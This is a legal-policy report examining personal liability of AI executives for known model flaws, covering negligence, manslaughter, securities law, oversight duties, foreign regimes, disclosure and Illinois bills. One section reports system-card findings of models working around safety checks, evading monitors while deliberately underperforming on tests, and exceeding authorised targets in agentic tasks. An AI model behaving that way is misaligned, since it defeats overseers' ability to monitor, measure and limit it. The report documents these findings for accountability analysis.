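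The chief executive knew of the hazard, could have delayed the launch and approved it anyway. This route is the most likely to succeed. The executive would reply that approval was reasonable, perhaps because the tests used unusually hard cases, the chatbot helped many people in distress and rivals had released models with similar flaws. The family would have a stronger case if an engineer had offered a fix that needed only another week. If someone had softened the memo, the family would have to argue that the executive should have asked for the numbers, which is harder.

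The family could try suing the company under strict product liability, without having to prove carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, so it is unclear whether they will extend the rule to language models. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. Even where it applies, strict liability normally falls on the businesses that make and sell a product, so a claim against the chief executive would probably depend on negligence. Negligence is harder to show while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging, as Axios notes they are.

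### Manslaughter and endangerment

Involuntary manslaughter is an unintended killing through recklessness or, in some states, gross negligence. In California, where ordinary carelessness is not enough, prosecutors would have to prove that the chief executive acted in a way that created a high risk of death or great bodily injury, that a reasonable person would have realised this, and that the act caused the death.

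A person can commit manslaughter by encouraging a suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had told her boyfriend over the phone to get back into a truck that was filling with carbon monoxide. But Carter knew that a particular person was in immediate danger, while the chief executive approved a product for many strangers. The 3% in the memo was also the rate of bad replies, which is much higher than the rate of deaths. A manslaughter charge over the launch would therefore probably fail. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the executive had refused to change anything after the company received reports of several deaths.

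In New York, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury to someone else, even if no one is hurt. A prosecutor could in theory charge the chief executive before any user died, but would have trouble showing that the risk to any particular person was substantial. California has no general offence of this kind.

A California law comes closer than SB 53 to holding an executive personally responsible for hiding a known flaw. Since 1991, a manager who knows of a "serious concealed danger" in a product has had to report it to the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees within 15 days, or immediately if there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. Failing to do so is a crime with a maximum sentence of three years.

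The law probably would not cover the chatbot. The danger must fall under one of the agencies the law lists, such as the FDA or the car safety regulator, and none of them clearly regulates ordinary chatbots. Normal use of the product must also create a substantial probability of death or serious harm. Even if the law did apply, managers would only have to warn employees, so users might still not learn of the danger.

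### Crimes that do not require knowledge

For some offences, prosecutors do not have to prove that an executive knew about the violation. This responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from a 1943 case against Joseph Dotterweich, whose company bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him over mislabelled and adulterated drugs but could not agree on whether to convict the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because federal food and drug law put the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even if they were otherwise innocent.

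In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the head of a much bigger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found the same problem in Baltimore the next year. By March 1972 the problem there had lessened but not disappeared. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive.

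The court upheld Park's conviction on five counts, with a fine of $50 for each. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to show that he knew about the rodents in Baltimore. Park said he had justifiably relied on his staff, but the Philadelphia letter showed that he had been warned his system was not working.

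An executive can defend against a charge like this with evidence that they were "powerless" to prevent the violation. The government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the executive could have prevented it. Three justices dissented in *Park* because they thought the trial judge had left the jury to decide what "responsible" meant. They accepted that an officer could be guilty of a negligent failure, but wanted the jury told clearly that it had to find negligence to convict.

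If this doctrine covered the chatbot, a softened memo would not protect the chief executive. The prosecution would ask whether the chief executive had the power to stop the launch, and chief executives normally have that power. But the doctrine applies only where there is an underlying crime that does not require knowledge. Courts have mostly found such crimes in laws on food, drugs, medical devices and the environment. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois provide for civil penalties against companies, so there is no crime to attribute to the chief executive.

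The result could change if the company marketed the chatbot as a treatment for depression. The FDA might then regulate it as a medical device, and failing to report a dangerous malfunction can be an offence under the same Act under which Park was convicted. An executive with authority over the reports could be liable without having read them.

### Misleading investors, consumers or officials

Federal securities law punishes false or misleading statements about material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors suing for fraud must typically prove that the person responsible for such a statement acted intentionally or recklessly, and that the investors relied on the statement when they traded and lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not have to prove reliance or loss. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted wilfully.

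The main obstacle to a fraud claim by investors is that companies may generally keep quiet about bad news. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a half-truth can break the main rule against misleading investors, but that silence alone does not, even if another rule required disclosure. If the chief executive never discussed self-harm tests with investors, a fraud claim over the 3% would probably fail. The claim would be much stronger if the executive had told investors that "extensive testing found no serious safety problems" while the memo was on file, and the share price had fallen when the truth came out.

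The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to certify, among other things, that to their knowledge each annual and quarterly report contains no materially false statement, and that the company has controls to bring important information to them. A separate criminal provision punishes officers who knowingly certify a report that does not meet the Act's requirements, which mainly concern financial reporting. Certifying a report that never mentions the chatbot's safety would be poor evidence of a crime unless the flaw was important to the company's finances.

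The certification duty does not apply to private companies, though ordinary fraud rules cover their shares. The duty has applied to the heads of Google's parent company and Meta for years. The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning trillion-dollar public offerings. Listing their shares would extend the duty to their chief executives.

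Under consumer protection law, state attorneys general can act against deceptive claims about a product even if the victims own no shares. Many courts hold individuals liable if they took part in the deception or had authority to control it, but usually require some knowledge before ordering them to pay. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Sam Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another suit under consumer protection laws. In the example, the memo alone would not be enough for such a case, but the case might succeed if the chief executive had also approved an advertisement that called the chatbot safe for vulnerable teenagers.

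Lying to the federal government about a matter within its authority is also a crime. Prosecutors must prove that the statement was false and material, and that the person made it knowingly and wilfully. The law applies even if the statement was not made under oath and the government had no power to demand it. An executive who volunteered a model for federal testing and then lied about the results of the company's own tests could therefore be guilty. Staying silent about those results would usually not be a crime under this law, because silence normally counts as concealment only if there is a legal duty to speak.

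The chief executive in the example has not told officials anything, so this charge would fail. A false report to a state would normally fall under state law instead. New York, for example, makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement. When the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, that older law could apply to an executive who knowingly filed a false incident report.

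### Directors who do not look

Delaware law matters because many American companies are incorporated there, including OpenAI's main operating company. Directors of Delaware companies owe a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They can breach it by making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or by having a system and consciously failing to monitor it. Since 2023, Delaware's Court of Chancery has also applied the duty to senior officers.

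Shareholders normally bring these cases on behalf of the company. Before a court will hear the claim, they must either ask the board to sue or explain why the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. If they win, the damages go to the company, so the family of a user who died would receive nothing from the suit.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2019), a shareholder sued over a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. According to the complaint, the company received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Managers told the directors that an audit had gone well, but the board's minutes did not mention the positive tests.

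The court allowed the case to continue because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream. It did not find the directors liable. Blue Bell argued that it had safety manuals, outside auditors and regular government inspections, but the court said these did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

A weak system for reporting risks to the board is usually enough to defeat a *Caremark* claim. The *Marchand* opinion cites an earlier decision that dismissed such a claim over deaths and injuries at General Motors. GM had a reporting system, and the shareholders complained that it should have been better. Courts call this one of the hardest claims to win in corporate law, because the shareholder must show bad faith, and an incompetent director may be acting in good faith.

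The outcome of a claim over the chatbot would therefore depend on facts that are not in the memo. If the company sold only chatbots and its board had no way of hearing about safety tests, the directors could be held liable. If a safety committee met regularly and was told the 3% figure, a claim over the decision to launch would probably fail, since Delaware courts rarely second-guess lawful business risks. The chief executive would face a much greater risk of liability for knowingly breaking the law by launching, for example by ignoring a safety framework that SB 53 required the company to follow.

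### What makes AI cases harder

A flaw can be almost certain to harm someone even when the danger to each person is small. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 30,000 conversations in which the chatbot encourages self-harm leads to a serious injury. The company should expect three injuries, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. But each person in distress who starts a conversation faces only a 3 in a million risk of injury from the flaw.

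A chief executive could be nearly certain that launching a chatbot with a known flaw would injure someone. Criminal courts are reluctant to treat such a statistical prediction as knowledge that a person will be hurt. A builder who starts a long tunnel can also predict injuries, but we do not normally call the builder a criminal unless the risk was unjustified. Prosecutors would have to argue about the chatbot's benefits and the cost of a fix, as they would in a recklessness case.

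The 3% also does not show that the flaw caused any particular death. Families suing an AI company may find causation easier to prove than people who blame an illness on pollution, because the company will often have a transcript of the conversation. They would still have to show that the chatbot's replies made a difference to someone who was already in distress. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that courts can handle this uncertainty because they already deal with similar doubts in medical malpractice cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment.

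For some harms, a court may not need to know how the model works. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, the circumstances alone may let a court infer fault. Self-harm cases are harder because the user's decision comes between the flaw and the injury. Defendants can argue that this decision breaks the chain of causation or that the user shares the blame. OpenAI has pointed to a teenager's breach of its terms of use, according to the family's lawyer in ThePrint.

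This defence is weaker when the test predicted the user's reaction. The judge in *Garcia* accepted that a company ordinarily has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has custody of the person. But she found that the mother had sufficiently alleged a separate basis for a duty, because the defendants had released a product that created a foreseeable risk they could control. Some courts have also applied product liability to social media despite the role of users' behaviour, according to Lawfare. A company that simulates conversations with people at risk of self-harm would find it hard to claim that it had not considered such users.

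With AI agents, the model's own decisions come between the executive and the harm. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material without permission. Nobody can sue the agents, and both the user and the developer can say they neither intended nor foresaw the copying. The paper suggests that courts examine what the system was designed to pursue, what it could predict and how its safeguards worked, as evidence of the choices people made.

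Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from blaming the harm on the system itself, according to PYMNTS. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law does not make an executive liable for what the company's model did, so the claimant still has to show what the executive did wrong.

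A large developer also spreads its decisions over many people. Some courts have convicted a company by combining what different employees knew, but they do not do this for an individual. If the tester knew the rate, the safety lead knew the number of users and only the executive knew that a delay was possible, perhaps nobody knew enough to be reckless. The doctrine in *Park* avoids this problem by basing liability on authority instead of knowledge.

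Doubt over whether a model is a product affects the company more than the executive, because negligence does not require a product. The judge in *Garcia* treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the app. The judge was also not prepared to accept, at that early stage, the defendants' argument that free speech rights protected the chatbot's output. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) warns that courts have not definitively classified AI as a product, though juries may treat it like one if the harm was foreseeable and the design looks unreasonable.

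Executives may struggle to decide what warning would be good enough. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains that uncertain outputs make known failures hard to describe without overstating the danger or making the product less useful. A warning that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would be easy to write, but a parent would learn very little about the 3% from it.

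### Laws that name a person in advance

British financial regulators require a responsible person to be named in advance, which spares them much of the search for one after a breach. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can fine that manager or restrict their work after showing that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It does not have to prove that the manager knew about the breach.

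If an AI developer worked under such a regime, the person responsible for safety testing could not defend themselves just by saying that nobody had told them about the 3%. The regulator could ask why they had no system for hearing about it. But they could defend themselves after a bad outcome by showing that they had taken reasonable steps. The regime covers a bank that gives customers a faulty chatbot, but it covers the company that trained the underlying model only if that company is also a regulated financial firm.

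The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is narrower. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from an online service and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company fails to comply, that manager can face up to two years in prison unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. If the company commits the offence of defying certain child safety orders, managers who consented to it, connived in it or were negligent can also face prosecution.

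As first passed, the Act covered some chatbots, such as those that search the web, but it was unclear whether it covered every private conversation with one. If it covered the chatbot in the example, releasing it with a known flaw would not by itself make the named manager criminally liable. But if Ofcom demanded the self-harm results and the company held back the 3%, the manager would have to explain what they had done to make sure the company's answer was accurate. Unlike in a manslaughter case, the prosecution would not have to prove that the flaw injured anyone.

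Chinese laws often provide for fines on both the company and "the persons directly in charge" for the same breach. Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, a provider that discovers a security flaw in its product must fix it, tell users and report it to the authorities. If the provider refuses to correct its failure or endangers network security, the person in charge faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) under the law as first passed. For serious breaches of China's 2021 law on personal information, authorities can fine a responsible individual up to 1 million yuan and ban them from senior posts.

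Officials can impose these fines without proving that the executive intended harm, though an executive who can prove they were not at fault may avoid them. Unlike the American and European AI laws, the Cybersecurity Law combines a duty to tell users about known flaws with a penalty for a named individual. It may not help the chatbot's users, since encouraging self-harm is not obviously a security flaw. Officials also have wide discretion over whom to punish, so it is hard to judge an executive's real risk from the text of the law alone.

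EU law mostly places liability on companies. Fines under the AI Act fall on the provider of a model, which in practice is almost always a company. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, so claimants in Europe will not have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product, as claimants in the United States do. But claims under the directive go against manufacturers and certain other businesses, and an executive does not become a manufacturer merely by approving a defective chatbot.

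The EU AI Act's rules for frontier models do not make executives personally liable, but EU countries can still use their own criminal and negligence laws against them. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules also require member states to ensure that managers of many important businesses can be held liable for failing to oversee their security measures.

### Who actually pays

Even when a court finds an executive liable, the company often pays through indemnification. In a case brought by an outsider, Delaware lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and judgments if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed their conduct served, or at least didn't oppose, the company's interests. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to believe their conduct was unlawful. If the chief executive lost a negligence case over the chatbot, the company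 could probably pay the whole award.

Companies can also advance an officer's legal fees before a case is decided, provided the officer promises to repay the money if they prove not to be entitled to it. This matters even to an innocent executive, because defending a long case can be ruinously expensive. It also means that being sued, or even losing in court, may cost the executive very little.

In an oversight claim, the company seeks compensation from the officer. Delaware law does not let the company pay the damages or settlement on the officer's behalf, because it would be paying itself. It can usually pay the officer's legal costs unless the officer loses.

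Directors' and officers' insurance can fill this gap. The Side A part of a typical policy pays executives directly when the company is unable or not allowed to indemnify them. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but often only after a final judgment, so an executive who settles may stay covered. Many also exclude claims for bodily injury, so the family's lawsuit might fall outside the executive's policy, leaving the company or its general liability insurer to pay.

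Some penalties are designed to fall on the executive personally. The SEC often makes people who settle agree not to seek reimbursement for their penalties. British financial firms must not pay or insure against fines that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on their managers. Insurance generally cannot cover criminal fines either. Prison sentences and court bans on running a company also fall on the executive alone.

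## Would disclosed test results expose the leaders who knew?

A published test result usually proves that a company knew about a flaw, but not that any particular person did. If the chatbot's developer had put the 3% figure in its system card, the family of a user who died could show that the company had the figure by launch day, but not that the chief executive had read the memo.

### From a result to a name

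Suppose the testers record the 3% on 2 March, the safety lead emails the memo to the chief executive on 9 March, and the chief executive approves the launch on 30 March. A family who can prove all this can argue that the chief executive had three weeks to ask for a fix. If they can't prove when the testers got the result, the company can suggest that the result came too late. Without the email, they can only argue that the chief executive should have asked about self-harm. If nobody recorded the approval, each executive can say that someone else made the decision.

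Recent system cards are fairly open about flaws. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model had worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses during internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

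The cards are vaguer about when the company learned of a problem. OpenAI's card has a change log, which shows that on 22 September the company corrected some health results because it had misconfigured the test, but not when anyone noticed the mistake. OpenAI also wrote that it realised "soon after" tightening controls in response to the Hugging Face breach that Astra might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability, but it didn't give the date a court would want.

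A test result without a date doesn't show how long a company knew about a flaw before disclosing it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when given difficult or impossible tasks without the safeguards that protect customers. Astra never did. OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face breach, so it must have found the 48% figure between late July and Astra's release on 3 September, but the announcement doesn't give the date. If OpenAI got the result in July, people there knew about it for over a month before the public did, whereas a result from the end of August would have been published almost at once.

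Names are harder to find. Anthropic says that outside testers contribute to "our launch decision-making" but does not name the person who decides. According to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement about risk. An outsider could find out who held that job at the time, but the person who judges the risk may not be the one who approves the release.

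The new state laws do little to fill these gaps. The table shows what Illinois requires in each document. California's rules are very similar, but they don't require an audit.

| Document | The flaw | When the company knew | Who was told | Who approved release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency report** | Summary, catastrophic risks only | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| **Incident report** | Short description of the incident | Not required | Not required | Not required |
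| **Audit report** | Only if relevant to compliance | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the auditor assesses how the company designates responsible senior staff |
| **Employee concerns shared internally** | Whatever the employee reported | Usually clear from the date of the report | Officers and directors | Not required |

An incident report must give the date of the incident, but it need not give the date the company learned of it. Suppose an incident happens on 1 June and the company reports it on 22 June. The company has complied if it learned of the incident on 20 June, but has broken the 72-hour rule if it learned on 2 June. The report could look the same in both cases unless officials ask when the company learned. The audit report must list everyone who worked on the audit, but it need not name anyone who approved a model.

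OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face breach was much more useful because it gave dates and showed which teams had seen the warnings. But no frontier AI law required that level of detail, and the report came only after an attack.

A certification could supply the missing names. The chief executive might have to sign a statement that they received the self-harm results on 9 March and approved the release on 30 March. But if the executive could certify that the card was complete "to my knowledge", as company heads do under Sarbanes-Oxley, they could sign without having seen the memo. A better form would list the serious findings and require each manager who reported them upward to sign too. The final signer would need the power to stop the launch, or the company could give the job to a compliance officer whose objections it could ignore.

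A signature would not prove that the chief executive had understood the memo. It would make it very difficult to deny having received it.

### Who can use a report

Most people who read a system card cannot make the company tell them anything more. A journalist can compare the card with what executives have said elsewhere, ask a named executive when they learned of a flaw, and report any refusal to answer. The article may also persuade an employee to come forward.

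Shareholders have a little more power. In Delaware, a shareholder with a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing can inspect some company records, mainly formal ones such as board minutes. The shareholder in the Blue Bell ice cream case used this right before suing. A published failure rate could help justify a similar request to an AI company, but the minutes might only show that directors "received an update on safety".

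The directors can ask for the memo, question the tester and dismiss the chief executive. They may not want to, especially if they approved the launch. But once the company has published the 3% figure, directors who never ask about it risk a claim that they ignored an obvious warning.

A legislative committee can summon an executive by name and question them under oath. A single legislator usually can't compel anything, and the member of Congress who asked for OpenAI's logs could not force the company to provide them. In Illinois, the Attorney General and the emergency agency may pass confidential incident reports to the legislature, so its members could learn of a case unknown to the public.

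Prosecutors can use a report as a reason to investigate, then have a grand jury demand the emails behind it. A company cannot withhold them on the ground that they would incriminate it, although an executive can still refuse to testify.

The report helps an injured person most at the start of a lawsuit. American courts generally dismiss a civil claim unless it alleges enough facts to be plausible, and the claimant usually cannot demand internal documents until the case gets past that stage. The family may otherwise have only one transcript and a suspicion that there are others, but they can cite the published 3% to allege that the company had measured the problem, and they know from the report which test records to request.

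Many courts will not make a top executive testify unless the claimant shows that the executive has relevant personal knowledge that others lack. An email addressed to the chief executive helps show this much more than a model card that refers only to "we".

### Court documents and whistleblowers

Discovery, the process that forces each side in a lawsuit to hand over relevant evidence, can establish facts that a system card leaves out, such as who received a memo about a flaw and how the chief executive replied. But it often takes years and usually begins after someone has been hurt. Courts can also keep the documents confidential, and a settlement may end the case before anyone outside it has read them. Discovery and public disclosure work better together, because claimants can use a published report to decide what evidence to seek, then use that evidence to check whether the report was honest.

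A whistleblower can act sooner. For example, a tester who attended the launch meeting can tell investigators who else was there and which memo to ask for. The investigators would still want the memo itself, since the chief executive could easily dispute the tester's memory of what people said.

Under California's SB 53, covered employees can take certain safety concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, an employee who sues over retaliation need only show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

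SB 53 would probably not protect the tester who found the chatbot's flaw for reporting it. The law protects reports of a specific and substantial danger only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, and self-harm in separate conversations does not qualify. The tester could report that the company had broken the law, for example by publishing a misleading statement about its safety framework. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes that their employer has broken a law, so it might also protect the tester for reporting a false advertisement. But merely releasing a product with a 3% failure rate is not obviously illegal.

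LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several other weaknesses. The law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them for red teaming. It protects employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most employees whose work relates to safety, but a court could interpret it much more narrowly.

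Employees also can't easily judge in advance whether a danger meets the 50-casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk. A tester may be sure that a model is dangerous without knowing whether it could hurt 40 people or 60. New York's general whistleblower law covers a risk of significant harm to one person.

SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press, even in an emergency. It also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who made an anonymous report. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law lacks proper remedies. That seems too harsh, since employees can sue, but few people want to sue a major employer in their own industry.

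SB 53's internal reporting channel could be a more important source of evidence than disclosed test results. When an employee reports a danger, the company must send that employee monthly updates and include its response in quarterly reports to officers and directors. If an employee reported a danger in January, the company's records should show that its directors had heard by spring, and what they were told the company was doing about it. But the company doesn't have to share a report with an officer it accuses, so there may be no record that the executive under most suspicion knew of the danger.

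Illinois has copied most of these rules and added its emergency agency as a place to report. It also exempted employees' reports from public records requests, so the public would probably learn about them only through a leak or a court case.

### How disclosure can protect leaders

An executive may have good reason to want a bad result published, because many legal claims depend on concealment. If the chief executive publishes the 3%, investors can't easily claim to have been misled about it, and a consumer protection case loses some of its best evidence. The family can still sue, but the company can reply that it warned people.

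OpenAI told the public about some of Astra's dangers before releasing it. *Path to Astra* described the company's safety work and promised transparency about the remaining risks. This disclosure was useful to anyone defending a computer network, and it would also help OpenAI's leaders if someone later accused them of hiding how well the model could hack.

A legally required warning can partly protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal law requiring health warnings on cigarette packets blocked some claims that manufacturers should have said more in their advertising, but smokers could still sue for deliberate fraud. That protection came from a clause Congress had written into the law, and the frontier AI laws contain no such clause.

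A warning generally has to reach the people at risk and tell them enough to protect themselves. Anthropic's section on suicide and self-harm begins on page 66 of a system card more than 200 pages long. A hospital's lawyers might read it, but a teenager who uses the model almost certainly won't. Hugging Face could have read every system card OpenAI had published and still had no say in whether OpenAI's agents attacked it.

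In many states, a warning also does not excuse a danger that the company could reasonably have removed. If an engineer had offered to fix the chatbot in a week, publishing the 3% figure would be a poor substitute for the fix. A company also can't necessarily escape a charge of concealment by mentioning the flaw somewhere in a large set of documents. General Motors had sent regulators thousands of reports and still had to admit that it had failed to disclose its ignition defect.

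Publication can also help the case against a company's leaders, because it proves that the company knew about the flaw. Anthropic published its 60% score for long conversations about suicide, so it could not plausibly say that it was unaware of the problem, though it could reply that it had changed the system prompt before launch. A card that reports a flaw is good evidence that the company's leaders took care if it also reports a serious attempt to fix it, but is closer to an admission if it reports nothing else.

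Disclosure probably helps careful executives and hurts careless ones, as long as courts can consider what an executive did about the flaw. A 2026 Illinois bill would have limited courts' ability to consider this for the worst disasters.

### SB 3444: publication in exchange for a liability shield

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February. The bill concerned "critical harms," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

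A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It would also have to follow the protocol before releasing the model. The report would summarise the developer's test results and what it had done about the risks. The developer could redact both documents to protect security or proprietary information. It would not need new documents for a model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

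Suppose a developer's testers got expert-level help with biological weapons from its model in 3 of 100 attempts, and a terrorist later used the model to make one that killed 200 people. Normally the victims' families could argue that the company had been negligent. Under SB 3444 they would have had to prove at least recklessness, which usually depends on someone's awareness of the risk. The bill therefore made it more important to prove what the company's leaders knew, but the documents it required did not have to include that information.

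It could also have rewarded ignorance. A chief executive who saw the 3% figure and approved the launch might have been reckless, and the company would then have lost its shield. If the safety lead had softened the memo, the company would have had a better chance of keeping the shield.

The bill protected the "developer", which it defined as a person or organisation that trained or began training a frontier model. It did not mention executives, though a chief executive might have argued that the definition included them. If a court disagreed, the families would have had a new reason to sue the chief executive, because they could do so for ordinary negligence.

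Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident. A company whose chatbot had encouraged self-harm in many separate conversations could perhaps have claimed the shield once 100 people had died or been seriously injured, but not after one death. Legislators can hardly have intended this, and a court might have avoided it by finding that the users' own actions counted as human intervention.

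OpenAI supported the bill. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified that differing state laws could create friction without doing much for safety, and that states should work towards a common federal approach. A spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they focused on serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. These are reasonable arguments for one set of safety rules, but not for making a company that follows the rules immune from negligence claims.

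Law professor Anat Lior made a similar objection in an interview for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). She said that companies that carry out highly dangerous activities do not usually escape liability just because they lacked intent or recklessness, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thought the bill required very little in return for near-total protection. PPC Land noted that American law makes companies strictly liable for oil spills and nuclear accidents. Nuclear companies also pay into insurance pools, which covered about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

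The bill was unpopular in Illinois too. Secure AI, a group against the bill, said 90% of the people it polled in the state opposed exempting AI companies from liability. That result may depend heavily on how the group worded the question, but even Cunningham wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include "sweeping liability relief".

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since the bill covered only very large disasters and excluded reckless or intentional conduct. Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

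SB 3261 would have come closer to revealing the chatbot's flaw than the current Illinois law. It applied to chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. Large providers would have had to publish summaries of their tests for risks to children, including self-harm, and report any resulting death or injury to the Attorney General within 15 days. Large frontier developers would have had to let any employee, not just safety staff, report a substantial danger anonymously inside the company. Auditors would have checked whether redactions were reasonable and whether the company's statements might be misleading.

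SB 3261 set penalties for breaking its own rules, up to $50,000 per violation for a chatbot provider and $1 million for a large frontier developer. Munis reported that the bill would make developers liable if their models injured a child, but it contained no such provision, and families would have had to rely on existing law. The bill also did not require any executive to sign the test results.

By mid-May, OpenAI had changed its position. In written testimony quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), Niedermeyer told the state Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence on that provision for support. The company's April statements did not explicitly defend the safe harbor, but it was the bill's central provision, so the mistake was easy to make.

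OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which became the Illinois law. The newsletter Transformer traced the bill to SB 3261, though the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) had the same title as the final Act. Whichever bill it came from, SB 315 kept the annual audit and dropped the rules on chatbots and children.

SB 3444 never got a recorded vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, takes the opposite approach to liability by expressly preserving people's rights under other laws. A developer and the executive who approved the release can therefore still face negligence claims, even if the developer publishes every required document.

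## Have AI executives faced legal consequences so far?

The investor Giorgos Tsetis (2026) wrote in October that "nothing yet holds the people at the top personally legally accountable" (*no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*). He argued that AI leaders stand to make billions but risk nothing personally if their mistakes endanger everyone else. Tsetis co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic, xAI, the computing company Positron AI and the science company Lila. Tougher rules could cost him money, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate, though he thinks accountability would help AI companies win customers' trust, which would be good for his investments.

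The claim goes too far as a description of the law, because an executive who negligently approves a dangerous product can already be liable. It is close to right about what has happened with unsafe products, but wrong about fraud. Families and states have sued several AI leaders over harm to users, but no court is known to have held any of them liable. At least one chief executive has gone to prison after faking the test results of an AI product. Tsetis does accept that an executive who misstates revenue to investors can be held responsible.

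### Families' lawsuits

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That October, she sued the company, Google and Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The founders had built a chatbot at Google, and they left to start their own company after Google decided not to release it, partly over safety. Garcia's case against them relied on the allegation that they therefore knew such a product was dangerous before they launched one. This would show that they knew of a general danger, which is weaker evidence than a memo stating a product's failure rate.

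In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims against the companies go ahead. The founders separately argued that a Florida court had no power over them because they lived in California. Conway let Garcia gather evidence on that point before deciding it. She never had to rule on whether the founders had been negligent, because in January 2026 they, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether either founder paid anything.

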